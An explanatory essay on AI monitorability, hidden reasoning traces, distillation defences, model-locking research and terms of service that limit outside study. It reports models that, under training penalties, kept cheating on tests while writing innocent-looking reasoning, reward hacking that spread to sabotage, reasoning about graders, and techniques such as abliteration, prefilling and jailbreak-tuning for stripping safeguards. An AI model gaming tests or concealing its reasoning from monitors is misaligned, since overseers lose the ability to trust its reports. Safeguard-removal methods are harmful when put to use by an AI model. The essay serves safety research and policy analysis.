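In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with reasoning traces than with only actions and final answers. Longer traces were easier to monitor. Two large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability, although OpenAI warns that much larger runs might. The clearest weakness was in detecting reasoning about flattering the user, which monitors did very poorly. OpenAI also cautions that its tests may be unrealistic and that models may recognise them as tests.

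The study also found that a smaller model allowed to reason for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. Choosing the smaller model requires more computing and sometimes gives slightly worse results, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Companies tend to underfund safety measures of this kind, because the company bears the drawbacks while much of the benefit goes to other people.

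### What happens when training penalises the trace

The best safety argument for hiding reasoning traces is that showing them gives a company a reason to train its model to write clean ones. A model trained this way may continue its misconduct but stop mentioning it in the traces.

In a March 2025 study, OpenAI lowered a model's reward whenever a monitor flagged cheating in its reasoning trace. The model cheated less and completed more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. In one example, a model trained without the penalty wrote that it would skip all the tests, then did so. A model trained with the penalty wrote a plausible discussion of the program, then replaced a test's check with a line that did nothing. The monitor was given only the trace, so one that also read the code might have caught the change.

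Google later produced a similar result by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of cheating not mentioned in the reasoning grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

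If cheating rose in proportion to those features, there were 126 cheats by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number not mentioned in the traces rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone counting suspicious words in the traces would have thought cheating was declining. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the traces, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from a single small run.

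Anthropic has made similar mistakes with models it went on to use. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* draws on Anthropic's disclosures. A technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning traces to the reward process in about 8% of training episodes. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, says the larger error significantly reduces its confidence in the traces. It adds that Anthropic's risk assessments did not rely much on the traces.

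In each case, the training process had access to the trace, and hiding traces from customers doesn't prevent that. Anthropic was already giving customers summaries when it trained Opus 4.6. None of these cases began with user complaints. The evidence strongly supports a rule against training on traces, but it supports hiding them less strongly because it doesn't show how often visible traces lead a company to break that rule.

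Redwood suggests that a company can test for the problem directly by altering a trace, leaving the rest of the episode unchanged, and checking whether the reward changes. It also thinks that reading 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance that at least one of the 100 is faulty is over 99.9%. For the earlier error, the chance is less than 1%. Outsiders can't run either check, so they depend on the company to look for such errors and report them.

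Researchers also need raw reasoning traces to find out how easily a model can control what it writes in them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats models' difficulty in doing this as reassuring, since a model that can't easily shape its trace can't easily deceive a monitor. But Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually strong control over its trace, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet.

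### Anthropic's restrictions on encrypted reasoning

Anthropic's programming interface returns Claude's reasoning to developers as encrypted "thinking blocks". Developers can't read these blocks, but they send them back with the rest of the conversation at the next turn so that Claude can build on its earlier reasoning. Developers could freely change the rest of the conversation before sending it back until 2026, when Anthropic restricted this. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the purpose of the restriction is to protect against distillation.

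The interface now checks that the messages, the developer's standing instructions and the list of tools that come before a thinking block are unchanged. If anything differs, the request fails. Developers can instead have the affected blocks dropped, and Claude then answers without that reasoning. The check covers all accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1 and three smaller models, it covers only accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts.

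Anthropic acknowledges that developers have legitimate reasons to edit earlier turns, such as shortening a long conversation, and offers other ways to do this. But it says distillers commonly use such edits to extract the reasoning. It again argues that copied models lack the original's safeguards, though the check applies to all of Claude's reasoning, dangerous or not.

Anthropic also limits the use of each thinking block from four models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, to the account that produced it and any linked accounts. It links accounts within one organisation automatically. Anthropic says the restriction protects private information in leaked transcripts and makes it harder for distillers to continue from a new account after a ban. A technical guide with the same title, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, says blocks are also tied to models, so Claude Opus 5.5, for example, can't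 read those from Fable 5.1.

Defenses against distillation may work well. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. The figure measures only data volume, so it doesn't show how much less capable the resulting models were, or whether the data kept from distillers included anything dangerous.

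But outside researchers had already shown in August 2026 that hidden reasoning traces could be recovered, according to The Stack's *Might Chinese labs have uncovered this reasoning-block decryption method first?*. Joachim Schaeffer, one of the researchers, thinks it would matter a great deal if a rival could train its own models on such traces. Someone determined to distill a model may be able to get its traces this way, while researchers who obey the terms of service still can't.

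### What outsiders can't test

Different studies need different kinds of access, and a summary is enough for few of them.

| Research question | What the study needs | What an ordinary customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Can a monitor detect cheating from the reasoning? | Raw traces and a record of the model's actions | Monitor only actions, answers and any summary |
| Does the summary leave out anything important? | The raw trace beside its summary | Nothing |
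| Does the reasoning affect the answer? | The ability to change the trace or the context separately | Compare answers with and without the whole trace |
| Will the model admit misconduct when asked later? | A new question with the earlier reasoning still in place | Ask, but read only the answer |
| When did a habit appear during training? | Raw traces from several stages of training | Nothing |

Hidden reasoning limits even OpenAI's research. For its December 2025 evaluations, it compared its own models with outside models that gave access to full reasoning traces, namely Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two Chinese models. The comparison didn't include Anthropic's newer models, from which readers would have learned more about the state of the field. University labs are in a worse position because they also can't read the raw traces of OpenAI's current models.

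*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* points out that outsiders have no tools for judging how faithful a summary is to the full trace. The summarising model might leave out a sentence about cheating as unimportant, and nobody outside the company would know whether the summary had dropped the sentence or the original trace had never contained it.

Anthropic's check on edited conversations mainly affects experiments that change one thing at a time. Suppose a researcher tells Claude that a project's manager wants a favourable report, lets it reason, then removes that instruction to see whether the earlier reasoning still sways the next answer. The edited request now fails. If the researcher drops the reasoning as well, two things have changed and the result is hard to interpret. The researcher can still start new conversations with different instructions, but that doesn't test whether the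 earlier reasoning still has an effect.

The limits on accounts make such work harder to repeat. If one university publishes a conversation containing encrypted reasoning and another continues it, Claude answers without that reasoning unless their accounts are linked. The support article lists no exemption for research.

Outside researchers can still ask a model follow-up questions after it has answered. OpenAI tested this in its December study with questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" Monitoring improved, but by less when the monitor had only the follow-up answer without its reasoning trace. Because outside researchers can't see that trace, they are limited to the less informative version of a promising test.

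Some questions can't be answered even with full access to a finished model. OpenAI has studied what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone might be grading or watching it, and found an increase in such reasoning across safety tests, capability tests and games. The company wants to track this reasoning throughout training, because a model may continue it after it stops writing it down. Tracking it requires reasoning traces from unfinished versions of the model, which customers never see.

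### Three ways to give researchers access

Researchers don't need anyone's permission to read and edit an open-weight model's reasoning traces, or to retrain the model under different conditions. Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute did this in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), which used openly available models and tools to repeat an Anthropic study. Anthropic had found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. The open models cheated just as reliably, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent.

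The team also found that when training included a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting behaviour, the model cheated but wrote in its trace that it was solving the problem properly. The Anthropic study hadn't described this effect. Other researchers can check the result, and a developer that uses such a penalty has reason to look for the same effect.

The difference between the two studies is harder to explain. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* notes that Anthropic used its real production coding environments, while Black and colleagues used programming-contest problems and models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models, tasks or training methods could explain the weaker result, but outsiders can't easily tell which without access to Anthropic's set-up. Results from open-weight models therefore may not hold for the strongest closed-weight ones.

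A company could also publish raw traces a year after a model's launch, when they would be worth less to rivals. MiniMax's quick move to a new Claude model suggests that distillers prefer the latest one. Old traces would let outsiders check the company's earlier claims about its summaries and monitoring. But they would come too late to prevent harm from the model, and publication would end any trade secret in them. The company would also have to remove customers' private information and dangerous details, and could use that step to remove embarrassing material too.

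Access for vetted researchers would do more for the models people are using now. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes giving full traces to safety researchers and to businesses that use AI for critical work, and letting regulators audit how high-risk systems reach decisions. Researchers can sign confidentiality agreements, which would usually preserve a trade secret. Anthropic offered access through its sales team for Claude 4, which shows that a company can make exceptions, but a sales team has little reason to favour a critic who spends almost nothing.

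The risk to a company of granting access depends on how many traces a study needs. A researcher needs roughly 1,000 examples of cheating to estimate a share like Google's 36.4% to within about three percentage points. If the model cheats on one task in ten, collecting those examples takes about 10,000 traces. That is far fewer than the more than 150,000 exchanges in DeepSeek's campaign against Claude, though a rival might still learn something from 10,000 good traces. The company could reduce the risk further by using tasks with little commercial value.

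Rare behaviour is much harder to study this way. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a researcher needs about 30,000 traces for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Collecting 1,000 examples would take about ten million traces, close to the size of MiniMax's campaign, and no company is likely to hand over that many. A company could instead run the researcher's monitor on its own machines and return only the results, or let outside evaluators search the traces in-house.

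## Methods for locking a model against copying and change

Hiding reasoning traces limits what customers can see. Other defences change the model's answers, its weights or the hardware it runs on, so that people who get hold of a model can do less with it. In December 2025, researchers working on these defences met at Lock-LLM, a one-day workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences.

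### One agenda for theft and misuse

The call for papers, NeurIPS's *Lock-LLM* (2025), linked the unauthorised use of language models to intellectual property theft, disinformation, the bypassing of safety training and a loss of public trust. It set five aims:

- An *un-distillable* model is hard to copy by training on its outputs.
- An *un-fine-tunable* model is hard to retrain.
- An *un-compressible* model loses quality when someone shrinks it to run on cheaper hardware.
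- An *un-editable* model resists changes to particular facts it has learned.
- An *un-usable* model carries marks or checks that let its owner prove ownership and trace its use.

The call mentions malicious changes, but the aims all concern the model owner's permission. Shrinking a model to fit an old laptop without the model owner's consent would defeat one of these locks but hurt nobody. The call also invited papers on fair access and on how these methods could be misused.

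Companies had little visible part in running the workshop. Six of its seven organisers worked at American universities and the seventh at Snowflake, a data company. Five of the eight keynote speakers were academics, one of whom also worked for a trading firm. The others came from Cisco, the recruiting-software company HireEZ and a US national laboratory. None was listed as working for a leading AI developer, although Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon had joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

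Some of these academics had built locks themselves. The lead organiser, Tianlong Chen, co-wrote *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the problem as competitors imitating models that required large "intellectual and economic investments". Kolter and another organiser, Avi Schwarzschild, co-wrote *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). Commercial concerns can therefore shape a research agenda without a company organising the work, because academics take up the problem and invite others to work on it.

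The workshop also hosted an award for two early-career researchers in trustworthy AI, and doctoral students were eligible. Eligible subjects included intellectual property protection and defences against unauthorised distillation, as well as privacy and robustness.

The programme for NeurIPS's *Lock-LLM Workshop* (2025) lists at least 41 papers but does not sort them by aim. Any count by aim would depend heavily on how the counter treated papers with several aims. For example, Gaikwad claims in *AlignDP* that a single method makes models un-distillable, un-fine-tunable and un-editable, and supports the claim with a toy simulation.

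Lock-LLM was billed as the first workshop of its kind, and it does not seem to have run again in 2026. Other workshops cover similar topics. The call for *SeT-LLM 2026* (2026), a workshop at the KDD data-mining conference in South Korea that August, listed model stealing and copyright protection alongside jailbreaks and privacy leaks.

### Answers that teach a student less

A language model chooses each token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A student model trained to copy it can learn more from the full set of logits than from the chosen token alone, because the logits also show which other tokens were close to being chosen. In *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to remove this extra information without changing the answer.

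They first work out how distillation from the original logits, Z, would adjust the weights of a practice student. Call the direction of that adjustment g. They then multiply the logits by a matrix M to get altered logits, Z′ = MZ, and work out the new direction, g′. Finally, they train M to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = C + λ · cos(g, g′)

C is a penalty that grows when the correct token gets a low probability, so it keeps the teacher accurate. The cosine is 1 when the two directions match and –1 when they are opposite, and λ sets the cosine's weight. In one training run the cosine fell from about 1 to about –0.2, so the altered logits would push the student slightly the wrong way.

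The table gives the accuracy of three student models on mathematics tests. All had Qwen2.5-7B as their teacher and trained on the correct answers as well as any logits they were given.

| Student and test | No teacher | Original logits | Altered logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, school mathematics | 68.4% | 73.1% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, school mathematics | 58.8% | 62.9% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harder mathematics | 49.4% | 50.8% | 44.0% |

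The second student used a different distillation method from the other two. In the last two rows, the altered logits made the student perform worse than it would have with no teacher. In the first row, the student kept more than two-thirds of the benefit of having a teacher. The teacher also lost some accuracy, falling from 53.8% to 50.4% on the harder test.

Most companies can avoid the problem this defence solves by not publishing logits, which leaves distillers with only the text. A rival who got altered logits and noticed the damage could discard them and train on the text.

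*Antidistillation Sampling* changes the text that the teacher model generates. According to Fang and colleagues, it uses a small proxy student model to estimate how much training on each possible next token would harm a student, then makes the harmful tokens more likely. *DOGe* retrains the teacher's final layer to make its predictions harder to imitate. Both methods have to alter the text enough to impair a student's training while keeping it useful to customers, and Fang and colleagues think such methods make the writing worse. Such changes could also make reasoning traces less reliable as evidence of how the model reached its answer.

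Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared nine simpler defences. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts on mathematics, coding and general tasks. Jiang applied each defence to the answers, trained a smaller Qwen model on the result, and computed two measures:

- effectiveness = the student's score with the defence ÷ its score without it
- cost to users = 1 – (the teacher's score with the defence ÷ its score without it)

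A good defence makes the first number low and keeps the second near zero.

| Defence | Student: mathematics | Student: coding | Average cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | – |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 0.07 |
| 30% of answers made wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 0.10 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 0.31 |
| Answers cut to 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 0.05 |

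Only removing the reasoning made a large difference, and only in mathematics. Even a student model trained on data with 30% deliberately wrong answers did about as well as before on mathematics and coding, and slightly worse in conversation.

The one success is hard to interpret. When Jiang removed the reasoning, the teacher's mathematics score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the working from a correct solution should leave a correct answer, so the procedure probably made many of the answers wrong. If it did the same to the training data, the student learned from mostly wrong answers, and the result overstates how much hiding traces protects a company. It also overstates how much accuracy users lose, because a model like o1 can hide its reasoning and still give customers the right answer.

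The coding scores matter most for safety because coding skill can be used for hacking, and none of the nine defences lowered the student's score by more than 3%. The test also favoured the defences, because the attacker asked each question only once and didn't check the answers. However, the teacher and student came from the same model family, which may have made copying easier.

*Un-Distillable LLMs via Entropy-Perturbed Logits* proves a minimum error for any student model trained on its altered outputs. But a student can have a high average error and still be good at finding software flaws. None of these evaluations measured dangerous skills directly.

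### Weights that are expensive to retrain

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect and change every number in it, which defeats the simplest locks. Suppose a developer divides the weights in one layer by 1,000 and multiplies those in the next by 1,000. In many networks the two changes cancel, so the model gives the same answers, but fine-tuning becomes unstable. To remove this lock, an attacker only has to notice the mismatched layers and rescale them.

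*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, describes a lock meant to work even when the attacker knows exactly how it was built. The method, DLR-Lock, exploits the extra memory or computation that training a model requires compared with running it. A computer running a model can discard each intermediate result once it has the next one, but during training it has to store those results, or calculate them again, to work out how each weight should change.

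DLR-Lock replaces one of the main components in every layer of the model, a block called an MLP, with a long chain of thin steps that does the same job. Each step is:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + αᵢ · Uᵢ · σ(Vᵢ · norm(hᵢ))

Here hᵢ is a list of d numbers representing a token. The function norm rescales the list, Vᵢ reduces it to r numbers, σ applies a simple curve to each of them, and Uᵢ expands the result back to d numbers. The learned number αᵢ controls the size of the change. Each step needs about 2dr weights, so a block with P weights can hold roughly P/(2dr) steps. A small r gives a long chain, with many intermediate results to store during training.

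The developer first trains each chain separately to imitate the block it replaces, then trains all the chains together to match the original model's predictions. In the main experiment, which used the small model Qwen3-0.6B, each chain had 140 to 150 steps.

The lock made the model somewhat worse. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 40.3% to 36.8%, though training the lock for longer closed some of the gap on other measures. The lock also slowed the model. With the longest chains, a version with 8 billion parameters took 1.22 times as long to read inputs of 32,768 tokens and 2.35 times as long to read inputs of 1,024 tokens. Shorter chains barely slow the model, but they also weaken the lock.

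Fine-tuning became much more expensive. To reach the best result the locked model ever achieved, the original needed 4.8 times fewer tokens. The locked model also had to repeat calculations to save memory, which raised the cost of each token by a third:

4.8 × 4/3 = 6.4

The measured difference in computing time was 109-fold, but Sakamoto and colleagues say this overstates the difference for an attacker with better software. They also tried freezing the new components, training small add-ons instead of the whole model, and converting the chains back into ordinary blocks. None of these methods made it possible to adapt the model with little computation.

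Multiplying the cost of fine-tuning is a weak barrier when the original cost is tiny. Henderson and Lemley mention fine-tuning that removed ChatGPT's guardrails for less than a dollar. That would cost under $6.40 at 6.4 times the price, and under $109 at 109 times. The comparison is rough because it involves different models and tasks, but removing refusals generally takes far less training than teaching a new skill. The lock should therefore hinder a competitor who wants to build a better product more than a misuser who wants an existing one to stop refusing.

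Attackers can also share their work. Converting the chains back takes about as much effort as building the lock did, and works best with training data close to the developer's own. That would deter someone with a single task in mind, but one well-funded group could do it once and publish the unlocked model.

### From safeguards to locks

Research on models that cannot be fine-tuned began largely as safety work. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) aimed to prevent fine-tuning from removing a model's refusals or the limits on its knowledge of weapons. The method simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that those attacks fail. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, supplied much of the computing power, and the paper's stated purpose was to let developers release open-weight models without enabling malicious use. The paper claimed that its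 method was the first to withstand the demanding attacks it was tested against.

According to Sakamoto and colleagues, Domenic Rosati and colleagues introduced the term "model locking" in 2025 to mean making weights resistant to fine-tuning in general. That December, the Lock-LLM workshop combined this goal with protecting intellectual property. The Apple paper cites both aims and notes that open-weight licences forbid some uses but cannot technically prevent them. Safety researchers took part in this shift, including Adam Gleave, head of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, who co-wrote one of the workshop's papers.

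Safety and commercial protection call for different locks. A safety researcher wants to stop a model from relearning how to make weapons, but has no reason to stop a farmer from teaching it about soil. An owner who sells licences may want to stop both. DLR-Lock makes fine-tuning harder even for people with harmless aims, as Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that this also serves safety, because misusers can't avoid the added difficulty by choosing different training data. This is a fair point, since fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken a model's refusals, and a selective lock might miss such an attack.

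Selective safeguards have not worked well so far. *TamperBench* (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and found current defences largely unsuccessful. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on examples that combine harmful requests with jailbreaks. The benchmark exists partly because earlier papers each used their own attacks and measures, which made their claims hard to compare.

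Attackers may be able to bypass a model's safeguards without fine-tuning it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines two such methods. Abliteration finds the internal signal associated with refusing and removes it from the weights. Prefilling writes the first words of the model's reply, such as an eager agreement, and lets the model continue. Both can work on a protected model because the safeguards leave harmful knowledge from pretraining in place. The paper's partial remedy is to include abliteration among the attacks simulated during training, which reduced the success of both abliteration and fine-tuning.

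These attacks would probably get around DLR-Lock as well, since it works by making training harder and they don't require training. *Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling* addresses another workaround, in which an attacker who cannot modify an open-weight model distils it into one they can modify. The method scrambles the order in which the model ranks unlikely tokens, and the distilled students performed worse than models trained by a standard method without a teacher. So a developer who wants to keep safeguards on a published model may need to protect it against copying as well as modification. This is the best safety argument for combining the aims of Lock-LLM, although it depends on each lock working.

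### Marks that identify a model or its text

A fingerprint can help a model's owner prove that someone copied it, though it does not prevent copying. *OML* (Cheng, 2025) describes a way to add fingerprints through fine-tuning. The owner invents thousands of secret questions and pairs each with an answer that the model would be unlikely to give otherwise, but that isn't odd enough to stand out. The owner then fine-tunes the model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary data to preserve its other skills. To check a suspicious service, a verifier asks it some of the secret questions. If enough answers match, the service is probably running that model or one derived from it.

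Cheng reports adding 24,576 fingerprints to Llama 3.1 8B, about a hundred times more than in earlier work, without making the model less useful. The number matters because each check may reveal the fingerprint questions it uses. If each check uses ten questions and the suspected copier then blocks them, the owner can run about 2,450 checks.

The fingerprints survived ordinary fine-tuning, but Cheng lists several ways to weaken them, including distillation and merging the model with others. If a company runs a copied model only for itself, nobody checks it for fingerprints. Cheng also concedes that catching violations only after they happen may increase safety risks. If somebody used a fingerprinted model to plan an attack, the owner might be able to prove whose model it was only afterwards.

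A watermark marks the text a model writes. In a well-known method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, a secret rule marks a share γ of the vocabulary as "green" at each step, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Someone who knows the rule counts the green tokens, G, in a text of T tokens and calculates:

z = (G – γT) / √(Tγ(1 – γ))

If a watermark designates half the vocabulary as green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. A text with 130 has a z-score of about 4.2, which would occur by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts. Watermarks can help a developer trace copied outputs and help everyone else recognise machine-written disinformation, but paraphrasing weakens them.

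Related tests work without a mark. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares models' outputs to judge whether one was derived from another. The test is meant to help owners enforce licences and to help people find vulnerabilities, since a flaw in one model may persist in its descendants. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an open-weight model learned from a particular teacher, using only the student's weights and ordinary access to the teacher. Outside researchers could use such a test to check some of the public accusations of distillation. This kind of work obstructs outside study less than any other work at the boundary between property and safety.

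### Selling permission for each answer

Fingerprints are the modest, working part of a larger plan. OML stands for open, monetisable and loyal. Cheng's slides trace it to a September 2024 white paper for Sentient, a start-up combining AI with cryptocurrency, and Lock-LLM later accepted it. Under the full plan, people could download a model and run it on their own machines, but would need the owner's permission for every input:

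answer = M(x, s(x))

A locked model gives a useful answer only if the user's input comes with the right code. The model's owner issues a code for each input, usually for a fee.

The plan could improve safety, because an owner could refuse to issue a code for a dangerous request before any harm occurred. It could also support openness. Cheng objects to a few companies controlling AI and suspects that services sometimes secretly give customers a worse model. If a company published a locked copy alongside its online service, a customer who doubted an answer could run the same question through the copy and compare. This check would be useful if companies began to alter their answers to suspected distillers.

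Nobody can yet build the full version for a large model at a reasonable cost. If the code check is a separate piece of software, users can delete it, and disguising it only slows them down. Running the whole model while it stays encrypted gives much stronger protection but makes it about 1,000 times slower. Protection also has a theoretical limit, since anyone who can buy unlimited answers can eventually reconstruct what the model does. The owner therefore has to ration answers, which would also limit researchers who need many of them.

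Khan tests a simpler lock on small models in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*. A user with the right key gets normal answers. For anyone else, the lock scrambles the model's internal signals and blocks the reply. Different roles can have different keys, so a developer could in principle give a safety researcher more access than a customer. Part of the lock is ordinary code that runs beside the model and reduces its speed by about 40%. The lock looks better suited to a company's own servers than to weights that others run on their own computers, because they would control that code.

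### Running a locked model on someone else's computer

*DistilLock* (Mohanty, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Lock-LLM workshop, offers a way to train a small model on private data with help from a stronger commercial model. A hospital, for example, might want to train on patient records without revealing them to the model's developer, while the developer wants to keep its weights private from the hospital. The method protects both by using a secure enclave, an area of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read.

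Running a whole language model inside such an enclave is about 50 times slower than on an ordinary graphics chip, so DistilLock keeps only a small part of the work there. Before delivery, the developer shuffles the weights into a secret order, written as a matrix π. The enclave shuffles the user's input, x, in the same way, and the two cancel out:

(xπ)(πᵀW) = xW

W stands for the original weights and πᵀ for the reverse shuffle. The graphics chip does the heavy calculation with shuffled weights and still gets the right answer. Without the enclave, the model produces meaningless logits, and a student model trained on them gets worse. When the authorised training ends, the hospital keeps the student and the teacher is deleted.

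The enclave did less than 1.2% of the calculation in the tests. Mohanty and colleagues also simulated attackers who started a copy from the shuffled weights. On average, these copies were 0.98 times as accurate as copies built without any weights, while copies started from the real weights were 1.69 times as accurate.

These results assume that nobody can break into the enclave and that an attacker cannot work out the secret order. Mohanty and colleagues say that guessing the order is practically impossible, and even ten columns can be arranged in over 3.6 million ways. But a capable attacker would look for patterns instead of guessing. If the teacher was a fine-tuned version of a public model, for example, the attacker might match its columns against the public model's. Sakamoto and colleagues count shuffling among the changes that an informed attacker can detect and reverse, although they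 considered a model without an enclave.

Secure hardware improves safety when it keeps thieves from getting a dangerous model's weights. DistilLock uses it to let a model operate outside the developer's premises. The user's data stay private, so the developer can't monitor requests for misuse as it could on its own servers. The student model distilled from the teacher is an ordinary model that its new owner can change at will, and like an unlicensed copy, it may lack the teacher's safeguards.

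### When a lock stops a repair

Suppose a developer publishes a model that knows a lot about dangerous viruses, with a lock that makes all fine-tuning more expensive. A misuser wants to train away the model's refusals. Three outside groups also want to fine-tune it. A hospital wants to correct a systematic error it found in the doses the model recommends. A university team wants to remove the model's knowledge of viruses and publish a safer version. An evaluator wants to know how much the model could help a terrorist once its refusals are gone.

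The evaluator has to do the same training as the misuser, usually many times. The figures in this example are invented, except for the multipliers, which are the two that Sakamoto and colleagues reported. A training run costs $50 without the lock. The misuser needs one successful run, while the evaluator needs 200 to compare methods and make sure the result was not a fluke.

| | Misuser | Evaluator |
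|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 1 | 200 |
| Cost without the lock | $50 | $10,000 |
| Cost at 6.4 times | $320 | $64,000 |
| Cost at 109 times | $5,450 | $1.09 million |

The lower multiplier would hardly hinder the misuser, but it could end the evaluator's project. A real misuser might need several attempts, which would make the difference smaller. An inexperienced one might also give up at the first obstacle, and stopping many careless people has some value even if a few determined ones succeed.

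A stronger lock can also hide a model's dangers. An evaluator who can't fine-tune the model may conclude that it gives little dangerous help, but that would hold only until a group with more money unlocked it. The hospital and the university would have to wait for the developer to fix the model, and the developer might have little commercial reason to do so. Copies already downloaded would keep their flaws even after a fix. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues more generally that restricting access to models may undermine the safety the restrictions are meant to protect.

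The developer still has the original, unlocked weights and could solve much of this by giving them to vetted researchers. DLR-Lock also does not prevent outsiders from running or inspecting the published version. But if researchers had to get the unlocked weights from the developer, work that needs no permission on an ordinary open-weight model would need the company's approval. Outsiders would still gain from the locked release if the developer would otherwise have published no weights. They would lose if it would otherwise have published the model without a lock and the lock barely slowed misusers.

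| Method | What it protects for the owner | Misuse it can prevent | Outside study it can obstruct | How well it has held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered outputs | Skills that rivals could copy from answers | The spread of dangerous skills through copying | Tests that rely on unaltered answers or traces | Poorly in most tests; coding skill was barely affected |
| Locks on all fine-tuning | Control over who adapts the model | Retraining for harmful purposes | Repairs, removal of dangerous knowledge, tests of worst-case abilities | Raises costs, but one group could unlock the model for everyone |
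| Tamper-resistant safeguards | Mainly the developer's reputation | Removal of refusals and recovery of weapons knowledge | Tests of the protected abilities | Largely unsuccessful in 2026 tests |
| Fingerprints and watermarks | Proof of where a model or text came from | Little directly, though they help trace it | Very little | Useful against careless copying; distillation, merging or paraphrasing can weaken them |
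| Permission for each answer | Payment and control over every use | Any request the owner refuses | Any study the owner refuses or prices too high | No practical full version for large models |
| Secure hardware | Secrecy of weights on other people's machines | Theft and alteration of the weights | Inspection and modification of the model | Well in its designers' tests, which assumed a secure enclave |

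## What outside researchers may do with a company's model

The most capable models stay on their developers' servers, so outside researchers reach them through an account. The contract that comes with the account can rule out a legal study, and so can the software that checks each request before the model answers it.

### What the contracts forbid

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) bar individual customers from using Claude to develop "any products or services that compete with our Services", and give as an example developing or training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read literally, the example could cover a student who asks Claude for help with a program that recognises birds. It more naturally covers only competing models, but the terms don't define what makes a model a competitor.

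Anthropic's commercial terms, which govern use through its API, are narrower. A 2025 copy forbids customers to "train competing AI models" without Anthropic's express approval, or to help anyone else do so. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company terms, recorded the same clause in May 2026.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) keep the company's earlier ban on using outputs to develop competing models. Outputs include code, so the ban may also affect a researcher who builds a model with code from ChatGPT but never trains on its answers. Business customers have had more freedom. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) let them use outputs to train models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", and OpenAI's *Services Agreement* also refers to a "Permitted Exception". Under the 2023 wording, a safety team could train a filter to recognise dangerous requests, but might not be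 able to train a small chatbot to test whether refusals carry over from the model whose outputs it was trained on.

Both companies also ban reverse engineering, except where the law protects it, and this affects research on how models leak. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models through the ordinary programming interface for less than $20. They had OpenAI's approval to test the attack on its models. Without it, the work would have looked like an attempt to steal the company's property. OpenAI and Google then introduced defences, so the research helped protect both companies' property.

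Other rules affect how researchers collect data. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid automated access except through an API key or with explicit permission, and OpenAI's forbid extracting outputs automatically. Researchers can run thousands of tests through the API instead, but the same model may behave differently in the consumer app. Anthropic found that Fable 5, released in June 2026, handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and largely fixed this by changing the instructions the model receives in the Claude app. API tests, which don't include those instructions, could therefore mislead researchers about what app users see.

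Both sets of consumer terms forbid bypassing protective measures, which is what a researcher does when testing for jailbreaks. Anthropic also forbids any conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". An accurate study of a dangerous flaw could cause reputational harm. The clause therefore gives a cautious university lawyer reason to worry, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic would punish a critic.

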